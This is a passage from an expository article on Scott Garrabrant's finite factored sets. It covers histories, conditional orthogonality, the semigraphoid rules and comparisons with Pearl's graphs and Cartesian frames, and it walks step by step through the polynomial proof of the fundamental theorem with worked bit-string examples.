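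For example, let $S$ be the eight strings of three bits, and let the factors $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ divide the strings by their first, second and third bits.

| Partition | History |
|---|---|
| First bit | $\{b_1\}$ |
| Parity of the first two bits (do they match?) | $\{b_1, b_2\}$ |
| Third bit | $\{b_3\}$ |

The parity depends on both factors, since changing either of the first two bits changes it. The first bit is therefore strictly before the parity. The third bit is orthogonal to both and is neither before nor after them.

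A different factorization of the same strings gives a different order. The first bit, the parity and the third bit also form a factorization, because the first bit and the parity together determine the second bit. In this factorization, the parity is orthogonal to the first bit, and the second bit comes after both. "Before" is thus a relation between partitions in a given factored set, and the set of strings alone has no order in time.

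Garrabrant's example was the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells where each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbors. He took $S$ to be the set of all runs of the game from a square starting board, with one factor for each starting cell. The history of a cell at time $t$ is the square of starting cells at most $t$ steps away in each direction, which contains nine cells for time 1 and twenty-five for time 2. One cell is before another if its square lies inside the other's. He compared these squares to past light cones, the regions of spacetime that can influence a given event.

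David Spivak, a mathematician in the first audience, objected that checking this would be a gigantic computation. Garrabrant said he had built small patterns to make sure every starting cell in a square could affect the outcome. When a reader asked whether some other factorization might reverse the order of the steps, Garrabrant agreed that there was an "obnoxious number" of factorizations, each with a different definition of "before".

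A forum member writing as cousin_it questioned whether the relation has much to do with causes. Suppose Alice looks inside three envelopes, and Bob looks inside ten, including Alice's three. Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's, even if Bob opens all ten first and then tells Alice what three of them contain. Garrabrant partially agreed and said this was part of why he spoke of time rather than causality. When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from "before", Garrabrant began, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign."

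He did have several partial answers. The most exact is that $X$ is weakly before $Y$ precisely when everything orthogonal to $Y$ is also orthogonal to $X$. If the history of $X$ lies inside that of $Y$, the orthogonality condition follows immediately. The converse uses the partition given by the values of all the factors outside $h_F(Y)$. This partition is orthogonal to $Y$, so it must be orthogonal to $X$, and the history of $X$ can't contain any of those factors. The result naturally links "before" to orthogonality, but it doesn't remove the difficulty with the envelopes, where the order of the histories differs from the order in which Alice and Bob learned things.

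### Conditional orthogonality and the fundamental theorem

$X$ and $Y$ are *orthogonal given* a partition $Z$ if, for every part $z$ of $Z$,

$$h_F(X \mid z) \cap h_F(Y \mid z) = \emptyset.$$

Here $h_F(X \mid z)$ is the conditional history, the smallest set of factors that determines $X$ within $z$ and that $z$ does not entangle with the remaining factors. In the three-bit example, the parity of the first two bits and the parity of the last two are not orthogonal, because both histories contain $b_2$. They are orthogonal given the second bit, because one then depends only on the first bit and the other only on the third. Conditioning can also destroy orthogonality. The first two bits are orthogonal, but not given their parity, just as hearing the bell makes two coin tosses dependent.

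Garrabrant said he couldn't easily show why the definition of conditional history is natural, and defended it by its consequences. One is that conditional orthogonality obeys five rules that d-separation also obeys. In these rules, $Y \vee W$ is the *common refinement* of $Y$ and $W$, the partition that separates two elements exactly when $Y$ or $W$ does.

- Symmetry: if $X \perp Y \mid Z$, then $Y \perp X \mid Z$.
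- Decomposition: if $X \perp (Y \vee W) \mid Z$, then $X \perp Y \mid Z$ and $X \perp W \mid Z$.
- Weak union: if $X \perp (Y \vee W) \mid Z$, then $X \perp Y \mid (Z \vee W)$.
- Contraction: if $X \perp Y \mid Z$ and $X \perp W \mid (Z \vee Y)$, then $X \perp (Y \vee W) \mid Z$.
- Composition: if $X \perp Y \mid Z$ and $X \perp W \mid Z$, then $X \perp (Y \vee W) \mid Z$.

Probabilistic independence always obeys the first four but can violate composition. With two fair coins, the first toss is independent of the second and also independent of whether the tosses match, but the second toss and whether they match together determine the first. No factored set can reproduce all of these independences as orthogonalities. Garrabrant told the second audience that his framework "kind of doesn't believe in" the uniform distribution on four elements, and in the interview he suggested adding symmetries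 between factors to handle such cases.

The other consequence is the fundamental theorem. A *probability distribution on* $F$ is a distribution on $S$ that gives each element the product of the probabilities of the parts that contain it:

$$P(s) = \prod_{b \in B} P([s]_b),$$

where $[s]_b$ is the part of $b$ that contains $s$. This makes the factors independent of one another. The theorem, as the talk stated it, is that $X \perp_F Y \mid Z$ if and only if

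$$P(x \cap z)\,P(y \cap z) = P(x \cap y \cap z)\,P(z)$$

for every probability distribution $P$ on $F$ and all parts $x$ of $X$, $y$ of $Y$ and $z$ of $Z$. Dividing both sides by $P(z)^2$ gives the usual equation for conditional independence, and the undivided form also covers parts of probability zero.

The theorem needs "every" distribution because a single one can contain coincidences, such as the first toss being independent of the bell when both coins are fair. Garrabrant told AXRP that it is quick to go from all distributions to a single one in "general position", meaning one without such coincidences. The standard argument is that the equation above is polynomial in the probabilities of the parts, so if it fails for even one distribution on $F$, it holds for only a vanishingly small share of them.

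### Proofs shown and proofs promised

The talk contains just one full proof, for an example in which a statistical relation between two bits implies that one comes before the other. The two sessions gave this support for the main claims:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| All parts of a factor are the same size | A remark that the bijection with the product would otherwise fail |
| The counts of factorizations | A table of numbers |
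| Every partition has a history | A remark about intersections, in answer to a question |
| The histories of Game of Life cells | Garrabrant's report of his own tests |
| Every partition has a conditional history | A remark that the definition would fail without its second condition |
| The five rules for conditional orthogonality | A remark that the proof uses lemmas resembling theorems about entropy |
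| The fundamental theorem | An outline of the method in one sentence |
| The order in the two-bit example | A full proof |

In outline, Garrabrant had proved the fundamental theorem by defining polynomials associated with subsets of $S$ and using unique factorization among them. He recalled that the proof was "eight pages or something". When a reader could not prove weak union, Garrabrant replied with two lemmas he had used for the five rules. He gave no proofs of them and warned that they were not trivial.

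Several remarks show that a draft of the paper existed at the time of the announcement or very soon after it. When Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested introducing the framework through graphs, Garrabrant answered that "the paper draft I have" mentions graphs only as motivation at the beginning and in the section on applications. He told another reader, who wanted to discuss the work, that one option was to wait until he had posted "all the math over the next couple weeks". Ramana Kumar wrote in the chat on 23 May that he was already formalising the results in HOL, a proof assistant. None of these comments establishes that the draft contained a finished proof of the theorem.

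The public had to wait for the proofs. In the June interview, Garrabrant said that the transcript had all the important statements but that "you'd have to prove things yourself". A reader could do this for the claims about factors and histories, which need only short arguments, but proving the fundamental theorem was a lot to ask.

### Why the sets are finite

The second session and the interview both covered why the theory is limited to finite sets. The example was infinite strings of bits, with one factor per bit, partitioned by whether a string contains finitely many 1s. The answer can still be determined after ignoring the first thousand bits, or the first million, so no individual factor is needed. But it can't be determined with no factors, so there is no smallest set of factors that determines the partition, and the partition has no history. The argument about intersections works for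 two sets at a time, and therefore for any finite number, but not for infinitely many.

The theorem also fails. The counterexample uses two questions, whether a string is all 0s and whether it is all 1s. When the bits are independent, at least one of these strings has probability zero, so the answer to at least one question is certain. A question whose answer is certain is independent of every other question, so these two are independent in every distribution on the factored set. But each depends on every bit, and Garrabrant did not think it made sense to call them orthogonal. He expected the theorem to hold for infinite sets with finitely many factors, but his proof assumed that $S$ was finite.

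### How factored sets relate to Pearl's graphs

In the second session, Daniel Filan, who later conducted the AXRP interview, asked about a causal chain of three yes-or-no variables. He asked whether it wasn't "weird and crazy" that the natural factored set to try, with eight elements and the three variables as its factors, can't represent the chain. Distributions on a factored set make the factors independent. If the variables were rain, wet ground and slippery ground, for example, this factored set couldn't represent rain making the ground wet.

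Garrabrant replied that the factors should be independent sources that determine the variables. Rain is one factor, with two values. The second factor is a rule that determines whether the ground is wet, given whether it rains. It has four possible values: always wet, never wet, wet only with rain, and wet only without rain. The third factor is a similar rule that determines slipperiness from wetness. This gives $2 \times 4 \times 4 = 32$ elements, and a function maps each to one of the eight visible combinations. The histories of rain, wetness and slipperiness contain one, two and three factors respectively, and each history includes the previous one, so the order in time matches the arrows.

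He believed that such a conversion exists for every causal graph and preserves the order and d-separation, but he did not present it. He listed the proof among the jobs for someone who knows structure learning. He also said his class of models was larger than the class of graphs, because not every factored set comes from a graph. Later in the session he called graphs the larger class, apparently by mistake.

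Christiano offered a plainer description in the comments. In a causal model, each node is a function of its direct causes and its own hidden noise variable. Factored sets keep the independent noise variables, allow the visible variables to be any functions of them, and drop the graph. He thought the talk overemphasized the switch from variables to sets. Garrabrant found this view helpful but disagreed about presentation, because he hoped to use factored sets for much more than inference from statistics.

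Garrabrant thought his deepest disagreement with Pearl was about what a variable is. In a graph, a variable $X$ can have an exact copy $X'$, and an arrow to $Y$ may start at one and not the other. Garrabrant treats a variable as only the information it contains, so $X$ and $X'$ are the same partition, and $Y$ cannot depend on one and not the other. He called this view "variable non-realism". This philosophical position is built into the definitions, and a proof of the fundamental theorem would not settle whether it is right.

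### How factored sets relate to Cartesian frames

Garrabrant described factored sets as mostly the successor to Cartesian frames. A factored set is almost a Cartesian frame if it has two factors, one for the agent's options and one for the environment's, and comes with a function from its elements to possible worlds. One difference is that an agent with a single option would need a factor with a single part, which the definition of a factored set rules out.

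He told AXRP that the new theory grew out of dissatisfaction with the old one. A frame assumes that every agent option can be combined with every environment option, and that either can change while the other stays fixed. He had tried to derive inputs, outputs and time, but the theory still rested on this assumption, and trying to say what it consisted of led him to orthogonality.

Some of the older ideas carry over, including that of a subagent. In the interview he proposed that an agent $C$ is a subagent of $D$, relative to a partition $W$ of what matters in the world, if $C$ is orthogonal to $W$ given $D$. His example was a team that affects the world only through official channels. Someone who already knows the team's output learns nothing more about the world from what one member said in internal discussions.

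This relation is symmetric, unlike the version for frames, so $C$ and $W$ can trade places. Filan found it strange that a subagent could swap roles with the world, and asked whether restricting which partitions count as agents would fix this. Garrabrant thought it would, but he saw no good reason to add a restriction, because he was trying to avoid deciding what counts as an agent. He admitted that he was a little more confused about how to define an agent than he had been before factored sets.

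## The proof of the fundamental theorem, posted in summer 2021

Garrabrant posted the proof on 17 August 2021, 86 days after the transcript of the talk. Earlier posts in the sequence had given the definitions it depends on. The later paper numbers the results the same way.

Checking conditional orthogonality for partitions $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ of a finite factored set $F = (S, B)$ takes finitely many steps, but checking conditional independence in every distribution on $F$ involves infinitely many cases. The proof connects the two by assigning each event a polynomial whose variables stand for the probabilities of the parts of the factors. Orthogonality then becomes a condition on which polynomials divide which, and independence in every distribution an equation between polynomials.

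Since "factor" already means a member of $B$, the word for what divides a polynomial will be "divisor".

### Mixing two elements

The proof repeatedly builds new elements of $S$ out of old ones. For a set of factors $C$ and elements $s$ and $t$, let $\chi_C(s, t)$ be the element that agrees with $s$ on every factor in $C$ and with $t$ on the others. With three-bit strings and $C = \{b_1\}$, for example, $\chi_C(011, 100) = 000$, because the first bit comes from 011 and the other two from 100. Garrabrant calls $\chi$ the *chimera function*, after the mythical animal made of parts of others. He proves that a set of nontrivial partitions is a factorization exactly when every such mixture exists and is unique, however many elements it combines.

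For two events $T$ and $R$, $\chi_C(T, R)$ is the set of all mixtures of an element of $T$ with an element of $R$.

The eleven identities with the one-word proof "Trivial" are about this function. To check one, a reader only has to ask which of the original elements supplies each coordinate. The identity that matters most below is

$$\chi_{C \cap D}(s, t) = \chi_C(\chi_D(s, t), t).$$

On both sides, factors in both $C$ and $D$ take their values from $s$, and all other factors take theirs from $t$.

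### Step 1: history within an event

Conditioning on an event $E$ means ignoring all elements outside it. Let $X \mid E$ be the partition of $E$ formed by restricting the parts of $X$ to $E$. The smallest set of factors that determines $X \mid E$ does not work as a definition of its history, even for two bits.

Let $E = \{00, 11\}$, the event that the bits are equal. Within $E$, either $b_1$ or $b_2$ alone determines the first bit, because the bits match. The sets $\{b_1\}$ and $\{b_2\}$ are disjoint, and the empty set does not determine the bit, so there is no smallest set that does. Picking one of the two would not fix this, because if the first bit had the history $\{b_1\}$ and the second had $\{b_2\}$, the bits would count as orthogonal given $E$, even though each determines the other within $E$.

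The definition therefore has a second requirement. A set of factors $C$ *generates* $X \mid E$ if both of these hold:

- Within $E$, the values of the factors in $C$ determine the part of $X$.
- $\chi_C(E, E) = E$, so mixing two elements of $E$ along $C$ never leads outside $E$.

When the second condition holds, $E$ *splits* along $C$. This means that if a combination of $C$-values and a combination of the remaining values each occur in $E$, then $E$ also contains the two together. In the two-bit example, mixing 00 and 11 along $\{b_1\}$ gives 01, which is outside $E$. $E$ splits only along the empty set and $\{b_1, b_2\}$, so given $E$, each bit has the history $\{b_1, b_2\}$ and the bits are not orthogonal.

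An event splits along $C$ exactly when its size is the number of $C$-combinations in it times the number of combinations of the other factors. For example, the event that the first two of three bits match is $\{000, 001, 110, 111\}$. For $\{b_1\}$, the product is $2 \times 4 = 8$, but the event has only four elements, so it does not split along $\{b_1\}$. For $\{b_1, b_2\}$, the product is $2 \times 2 = 4$, so it does split.

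The *conditional history* $h_F(X \mid E)$ is the smallest set that generates $X \mid E$. It always exists, by the same kind of argument as without conditioning. Suppose $C$ and $D$ both generate $X \mid E$, and take $s$ and $t$ in $E$. Mixing $s$ with $t$ along $D$ gives an element of $E$ in the same part of $X$ as $s$, and mixing that element with $t$ along $C$ gives another. By the identity above, the second element is $\chi_{C \cap D}(s, t)$, so $C \cap D$ also generates $X \mid E$.

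Without conditioning, adding factors to a generating set always gives another generating set, but this can fail when conditioning on an event. For example, given that the first two of three bits match, $\{b_3\}$ generates the third bit but $\{b_1, b_3\}$ does not, because the event constrains $b_1$ and $b_2$ jointly and $b_2$ is not in the set.

The second requirement depends only on $E$, not on $X$. If a nonempty $E$ splits along $C$, it also splits along the factors outside $C$, since swapping $s$ and $t$ swaps the two sets. It also splits along the intersection of any two sets it splits along. The smallest nonempty sets along which $E$ splits therefore divide $B$ into blocks of factors that the event ties together. In the example, the blocks are $\{b_1, b_2\}$ and $\{b_3\}$. The conditional history of $X$ is the smallest union of blocks that determines $X$ within $E$.

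Orthogonality given $Z$ requires disjoint conditional histories in every part of $Z$, so it fails if the histories overlap in any part. Suppose $Z$ records only whether two bits are both 0. In the part $\{00\}$, both bits have an empty history because nothing remains to determine. The part $\{01, 10, 11\}$ has three elements and does not split along either factor alone, so both histories there contain both factors, and the bits are not orthogonal given $Z$.

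Deterministic variables need no special treatment. Garrabrant proves that $X$ is orthogonal to itself given $Y$ exactly when $Y$ determines $X$. For example, no causal graph is faithful to two separate coin tosses and the variable $W$ that records both results. In the factored set with the two tosses as factors, the tosses are orthogonal. They stay orthogonal given $W$, because $W$ fixes both and leaves them with empty histories. Neither toss is orthogonal to $W$, whether or not we condition on the other toss. These relations match the independences in the probability distribution.

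### Step 2: the characteristic polynomial of an event

The *characteristic polynomial* of an event $E$ has one term for each element, and the term is the product of the parts that contain the element:

$$Q_E = \sum_{s \in E} \prod_{b \in B} [s]_b.$$

Each part acts as a variable, a symbol that does not yet have a numerical value. For three-bit strings, let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the parts "first bit is 0" and "first bit is 1", and let $v_0, v_1$ and $w_0, w_1$ be the same for the second and third bits. The string 010 has the term $u_0 v_1 w_0$. The event that the first two bits match has the polynomial

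$$u_0v_0w_0 + u_0v_0w_1 + u_1v_1w_0 + u_1v_1w_1 = (u_0v_0 + u_1v_1)(w_0 + w_1).$$

Formally, Garrabrant allows a variable for every subset of $S$, which gives 256 variables when $S$ contains eight strings, but only these six appear in a characteristic polynomial.

Every coefficient is 1, and every term contains exactly one variable from each factor. No variable appears twice in a term, because different factors never share a part. Different elements have different terms, since two elements that are in the same part of every factor are the same element.

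For every distribution $P$ on $F$, substituting the probabilities of the parts for the variables in the same polynomial $Q_E$ gives $P(E)$. This works because, by the definition of such a distribution, the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

### Step 3: events that split have polynomials that multiply

The polynomial of the matching event was a product of two smaller polynomials, one for each block. Proposition 27 shows that this always happens. Let $\mathrm{poly}_C(E)$ be the polynomial that results from deleting all variables outside $C$ from the terms of $Q_E$ and keeping each distinct term once. For the matching event, $\mathrm{poly}_{\{b_1, b_2\}}(E)$ is $u_0v_0 + u_1v_1$, and $\mathrm{poly}_{\{b_3\}}(E)$ is $w_0 + w_1$. If $C_0$ and $C_1$ are disjoint sets of factors, and $E_0$ and $E_1$ are any two events, then

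$$\mathrm{poly}_{C_0}(E_0) \cdot \mathrm{poly}_{C_1}(E_1) = \mathrm{poly}_{C_0 \cup C_1}(\chi_{C_0}(E_0, E_1)).$$

Multiplying out the left side pairs every combination of $C_0$-values in $E_0$ with every combination of $C_1$-values in $E_1$. The mixtures on the right side have these same combinations. The variables from $C_0$ and $C_1$ are different, so no two pairs give the same product, and every coefficient stays 1.

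When an event splits along $C$, one can take $E_0 = E_1 = E$ and let $C_1$ be all the factors outside $C$. This gives

$$Q_E = \mathrm{poly}_C(E) \cdot \mathrm{poly}_{B \setminus C}(E).$$

### Step 4: there are no other divisors

A polynomial might also have divisors unrelated to the factors of $F$, but Proposition 28 rules this out for any factorization $Q_E = pq$ of a characteristic polynomial with $E$ nonempty.

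1. No variable can occur in both $p$ and $q$, because it would then occur in $Q_E$ with a power of at least two.
2. So when $p$ and $q$ are multiplied out, no terms combine or cancel. Each term of $p$ times each term of $q$ is a term of $Q_E$, with coefficient 1. All coefficients of $p$ must therefore equal a single number $r$, and all those of $q$ must equal $1/r$.
3. The variables of any one factor must lie entirely in $p$ or entirely in $q$. Otherwise some term of the product would contain two variables from the same factor, such as $u_0u_1$, and $Q_E$ has no such terms.
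4. So $p$ contains the variables of some set of factors $C$, and its terms are the combinations of $C$-values that occur in $E$. In other words, $p = r \cdot \mathrm{poly}_C(E)$.

The next three propositions identify the *irreducible* divisors, which cannot be broken down further. Step 3, applied once for each block, writes $Q_E$ as a product with one polynomial per block. If the polynomial of a block $C$ were a product of two smaller divisors, then by Proposition 28 each would belong to a set of factors, and together these sets would make up $C$. Every combination for the first set would then occur in $E$ with every combination for the second, so $E$ would split along a set smaller than $C$, which contradicts the definition of a block as a smallest such set.

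In the example, $u_0v_0 + u_1v_1$ is irreducible. Any divisors would have to separate the $u$ variables from the $v$ variables, but multiplying $u_0 + u_1$ by $v_0 + v_1$ also gives $u_0v_1$ and $u_1v_0$.

The blocks of an event thus correspond one to one with the irreducible divisors of its polynomial. Step 1 defined the blocks by mixing elements, without any algebra, so the rest of the proof relies on this correspondence to use theorems about polynomials.

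### Step 5: orthogonality as an equation

Lemma 3 states that the following are equivalent:

1. $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $Z$.
2. $Q_z$ divides $Q_{x \cap z} \cdot Q_{y \cap z}$ for all parts $x$, $y$ and $z$.
3. $Q_z \cdot Q_{x \cap y \cap z} = Q_{x \cap z} \cdot Q_{y \cap z}$ for all parts $x$, $y$ and $z$.

Condition 3 obviously implies condition 2. To get from 1 to 3, fix $x$, $y$ and $z$, let $C$ be the conditional history of $X$ given $z$, and let $C'$ be the remaining factors. Orthogonality puts the whole history of $Y$ given $z$ inside $C'$. Since $z$ splits along $C$, and within $z$ the part of $X$ depends only on $C$ and the part of $Y$ only on $C'$, step 3 gives

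$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_z &= \mathrm{poly}_C(z) \cdot \mathrm{poly}_{C'}(z), \\
Q_{x \cap z} &= \mathrm{poly}_C(x \cap z) \cdot \mathrm{poly}_{C'}(z), \\
Q_{y \cap z} &= \mathrm{poly}_C(z) \cdot \mathrm{poly}_{C'}(y \cap z), \\
Q_{x \cap y \cap z} &= \mathrm{poly}_C(x \cap z) \cdot \mathrm{poly}_{C'}(y \cap z).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line times the fourth contains the same four polynomials as the second line times the third, so the two products are equal.

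Proving that 2 implies 1 is harder and uses unique factorization. A prime number that divides a product must divide one of the numbers multiplied, whereas 6 divides $4 \times 9$ without dividing 4 or 9. Irreducible polynomials with real coefficients have the same property as primes.

Assume condition 2, and suppose some factor $b$ is in the histories of both $X$ and $Y$ given $z$. Let $C$ be the block of $z$ that contains $b$. The polynomial $p = \mathrm{poly}_C(z)$ is an irreducible divisor of $Q_z$, so it divides $Q_{x \cap z} \cdot Q_{y \cap z}$ for every $x$ and $y$. Then $p$ must divide $Q_{x \cap z}$ for every $x$, or $Q_{y \cap z}$ for every $y$, because if it failed to divide $Q_{x \cap z}$ for some $x$ and $Q_{y \cap z}$ for some $y$, it could not divide the product of those two polynomials.

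Say it divides $Q_{x \cap z}$ for every $x$. By step 4, whenever $x \cap z$ is nonempty,

$$Q_{x \cap z} = \mathrm{poly}_C(z) \cdot \mathrm{poly}_{B \setminus C}(x \cap z).$$

By this equation, replacing the $C$-values of any element of $x \cap z$ with those of any element of $z$ gives another element of $x \cap z$. The factors outside $C$ therefore generate $X \mid z$ by themselves, so its history cannot contain $b$, which contradicts the assumption. If $p$ instead divides $Q_{y \cap z}$ for every $y$, the same argument works with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged.

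### Step 6: from polynomials to probabilities

One half of Theorem 3, the fundamental theorem, is now immediate. If $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $Z$, Lemma 3 gives an equation between polynomials, and substituting the probabilities from any distribution on $F$ turns it into

$$P(z)\,P(x \cap y \cap z) = P(x \cap z)\,P(y \cap z).$$

For the other half, suppose this equation holds for every distribution on $F$. Fix $x$, $y$ and $z$, and let

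$$q = Q_{x \cap z} \cdot Q_{y \cap z} - Q_{x \cap y \cap z} \cdot Q_z.$$

By assumption, $q$ is zero whenever its variables are probabilities. But $q$ need not be the zero polynomial, because the probabilities within each factor add up to 1. For example, $u_0 + u_1 - 1$ is zero at all such probabilities but is not the zero polynomial.

Garrabrant gets around this by rescaling. Give the variables any positive values $f$, and divide each value by the total for its factor. If $u_0$ and $u_1$ are 2 and 1, for example, they become 2/3 and 1/3. The results are the probabilities of a distribution $P_f$ on $F$. Every term of a characteristic polynomial has one variable from each factor, so the rescaling divides all four polynomials in $q$ by the same number, which is $Q_S(f)$. Therefore

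$$q(f) = Q_S(f)^2 \left[ P_f(x \cap z)\,P_f(y \cap z) - P_f(x \cap y \cap z)\,P_f(z) \right] = 0.$$

So $q$ vanishes at all positive inputs, with no restriction on the totals. A nonzero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many roots, so it can't vanish at every positive number. Treating the variables one at a time extends this to polynomials in several variables. Hence $q$ is the zero polynomial, condition 3 of Lemma 3 holds, and $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $Z$.

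This half of the proof uses only distributions in which every part of every factor has positive probability, so the theorem would still be true if it required independence only in those distributions.

### Three bits: independence in every distribution

Let $X$ be the first two of three bits $b_1, b_2, b_3$, let $Y$ be the last two, and let $Z$ be the second. $X$ and $Y$ are not orthogonal, because both histories contain $b_2$. But once $b_2$ is known, $X$ depends only on $b_1$ and $Y$ only on $b_3$, so they are orthogonal given $Z$.

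Take the parts in which every recorded bit is 0, so that $x$ is "the first two bits are 00", $y$ is "the last two bits are 00" and $z$ is "the second bit is 0". Their polynomials are

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_z &= (u_0 + u_1)\,v_0\,(w_0 + w_1), \\
Q_{x \cap z} &= u_0\,v_0\,(w_0 + w_1), \\
Q_{y \cap z} &= (u_0 + u_1)\,v_0\,w_0, \\
Q_{x \cap y \cap z} &= u_0\,v_0\,w_0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The product of the first and fourth and the product of the second and third both equal $u_0(u_0 + u_1)\,v_0^2\,w_0(w_0 + w_1)$, so the equation holds whatever the probabilities are. There are 32 ways to choose one part each of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. In 24 of them, $x$ or $y$ has a second bit inconsistent with $z$, so both sides are zero. Of the remaining eight, one is the case above, and the other seven work the same way with some indices changed.

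As a numerical check, suppose the three bits have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 of being 1. Then $P(z) = 0.6$ and $P(x \cap y \cap z) = 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.336$, and their product is 0.2016. The product of $P(x \cap z) = 0.42$ and $P(y \cap z) = 0.48$ is also 0.2016.

Without conditioning on the second bit, $Q_S$ replaces $Q_z$. One side then contains $v_0 + v_1$ where the other has $v_0$. These are never equal when the probabilities are positive, so $X$ and $Y$ are dependent. In the numerical example, $P(x)\,P(y)$ is 0.2016 but $P(x \cap y)$ is 0.336.

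### Two bits: independence only by coincidence

In another example, $X$ is the first of two bits, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and $Y$ indicates whether the bits are equal. The history of $X$ is $\{b_1\}$ and that of $Y$ is $\{b_1, b_2\}$, so $X$ and $Y$ are not orthogonal. If both bits are fair, $X$ and $Y$ are still independent, just as the first toss was independent of the bell.

| | Chances 0.3 and 0.4 of being 1 | Fair bits |
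|---|---|---|
| First bit is 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Bits are equal | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Product of these two probabilities | 0.378 | 0.25 |
| First bit is 0 and bits are equal | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.25 |

The first column is enough to show that $X$ and $Y$ are not independent in every distribution. The polynomials show exactly when the independence fails. With $x$ as "first bit is 0" and $y$ as "bits are equal", they are

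$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_S &= (u_0 + u_1)(v_0 + v_1), \\
Q_x &= u_0(v_0 + v_1), \\
Q_y &= u_0v_0 + u_1v_1, \\
Q_{x \cap y} &= u_0v_0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The difference between the two sides of the equation simplifies to

$$Q_x Q_y - Q_{x \cap y} Q_S = u_0\,u_1\,(v_0 + v_1)(v_1 - v_0).$$

For the biased bits this is $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 1 \times (0.4 - 0.6) = -0.042$, which matches $0.378 - 0.42$. It is zero only if the first bit is certain or the second bit is fair. A fair second bit hides the dependence however biased the first one is, but these cases form a single line in the square of all possible pairs of chances. Any shift of the second chance away from 0.5 reveals the dependence, unless the first bit is certain.

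The argument about irreducible divisors also gives the expected result. The factor $b_1$ is in both histories, and its block has the polynomial $u_0 + u_1$. This polynomial divides $Q_S$ but neither $Q_x$ nor the irreducible polynomial $Q_y$, so condition 2 of Lemma 3 fails.

Given that the two bits are equal, no choice of bias strictly between 0 and 1 makes them independent. When both are 0, the difference between the sides is $-u_0u_1v_0v_1$, which is zero only if one of the bits is certain. Without the second condition in the definition of history, the bits could have counted as orthogonal here, and the theorem would have been false.

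### The semigraphoid rules

Theorem 2, from an earlier post, states that conditional orthogonality obeys the five rules that the talk listed without proof: symmetry, decomposition, weak union, contraction and composition. A relation that obeys the first four is a *semigraphoid*, and one that also obeys composition is a *compositional semigraphoid*. The usual axioms are about disjoint sets of variables. Garrabrant replaces the sets with partitions and the union with the common refinement, and drops the disjointness condition.

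Symmetry is clear from the definition. For decomposition and composition, the main fact is that the history of a common refinement is the union of the histories:

$$h_F(Y \vee W \mid z) = h_F(Y \mid z) \cup h_F(W \mid z).$$

The history of $X$ is disjoint from this union exactly when it is disjoint from both sets, so composition is as easy to prove as decomposition here.

The other two rules need lemmas. Lemma 1 states that if $X$ and $Y$ have disjoint histories within an event, learning the value of $Y$ does not change the history of $X$. This gives weak union. Contraction also needs Lemma 2, which expresses the history of a common refinement in stages:

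$$h_F(X \vee Y) = h_F(X) \cup \bigcup_{x \in X} h_F(Y \mid x).$$

The formula resembles the chain rule for entropy, where the uncertainty about a pair of variables equals the uncertainty about the first plus the uncertainty left about the second once the first is known. The proofs of the two lemmas are among the more intricate in the sequence, with long chains of nested mixtures.

The proof of the fundamental theorem uses neither Theorem 2 nor these lemmas, so a mistake in them would not affect it. The fundamental theorem also gives a second proof of the first four rules. It shows that orthogonality is equivalent to conditional independence in every distribution. Conditional independence satisfies the four rules in each distribution, so orthogonality satisfies them too. Composition cannot be proved this way, because conditional independence in a single distribution may violate it.

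### How hard the proof is to check

The polynomial part takes up about six pages of the paper. To check it fully, a reader must go through about sixteen numbered statements, including the results it relies on about factorizations, mixtures and conditional histories. Some steps need more care than others, and they differ in what they assume to be finite.

| Step | Main work in checking it | What the argument takes to be finite |
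|---|---|---|
| 1. History within an event | Following mixtures coordinate by coordinate | The number of factors |
| 2. Characteristic polynomials | Substituting into definitions | The set $S$ |
| 3. Multiplication | Showing that no terms merge | The set $S$ |
| 4. Divisors | Excluding every other way to divide $Q_E$ | The set $S$ |
| 5. Lemma 3 | Applying unique factorization in the direction from 2 to 1 | The set $S$ |
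| 6. Theorem 3 | Rescaling positive numbers into probabilities | The set $S$ |

Steps 2, 3 and 6 are routine algebra, and so is the direction of step 5 that starts from orthogonality. A serious error is most likely in Proposition 28 or the other direction of Lemma 3, both of which are short. Proposition 28 uses only the special form of characteristic polynomials. The other direction of Lemma 3 needs one outside theorem, the unique factorization of polynomials, which is in standard algebra textbooks. A mathematics student with a course in abstract algebra could probably work through the whole proof in a day or two, even with some slips in the text. The main nuisance is the number of empty sets to consider. For example, Proposition 28 requires a nonempty event, so Lemma 3 needs a separate line for the case where $x \cap z$ is empty.

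Small cases are also easy to test by computer. Two bits give a set of four elements with fifteen partitions, so there are $15^3 = 3{,}375$ triples $X$, $Y$, $Z$. A short program could compute the histories and the polynomials for each triple and compare the results. This would probably expose an error in the definitions quickly, though it would not prove the theorem.

Garrabrant wrote that he had assumed finiteness "fairly gratuitously". Step 1 still works for infinite $S$ if there are finitely many factors, because there are then only finitely many sets to intersect. Step 2 fails because an event with infinitely many elements would need a polynomial with infinitely many terms. If a factor is a real number with a continuous distribution, each element also has probability zero, so adding up the probabilities of elements cannot give the probability of an event. Garrabrant expected that the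 theorem could be extended to infinite sets with finitely many factors, but this would require a different argument from step 2 onwards. Later work took up the infinite case.

Garrabrant described three possible definitions of orthogonality for infinitely many factors. Under the first, $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal if disjoint sets of factors generate them. The second defines the history as the intersection of all generating sets, even if that intersection doesn't generate the partition. Whether an infinite string of bits contains finitely many 1s would then have an empty history and be orthogonal to itself. That looks wrong for a question with two possible answers, but it agrees with Kolmogorov's zero–one law, which implies that each answer has probability 0 or 1 when the bits are independent. The third merges the factors into finitely many groups and then applies the finite-dimensional definition.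 Garrabrant preferred the third because he conjectured that it can satisfy all five semigraphoid rules and that the other two cannot.

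## How time is inferred from independence, and what is not proved

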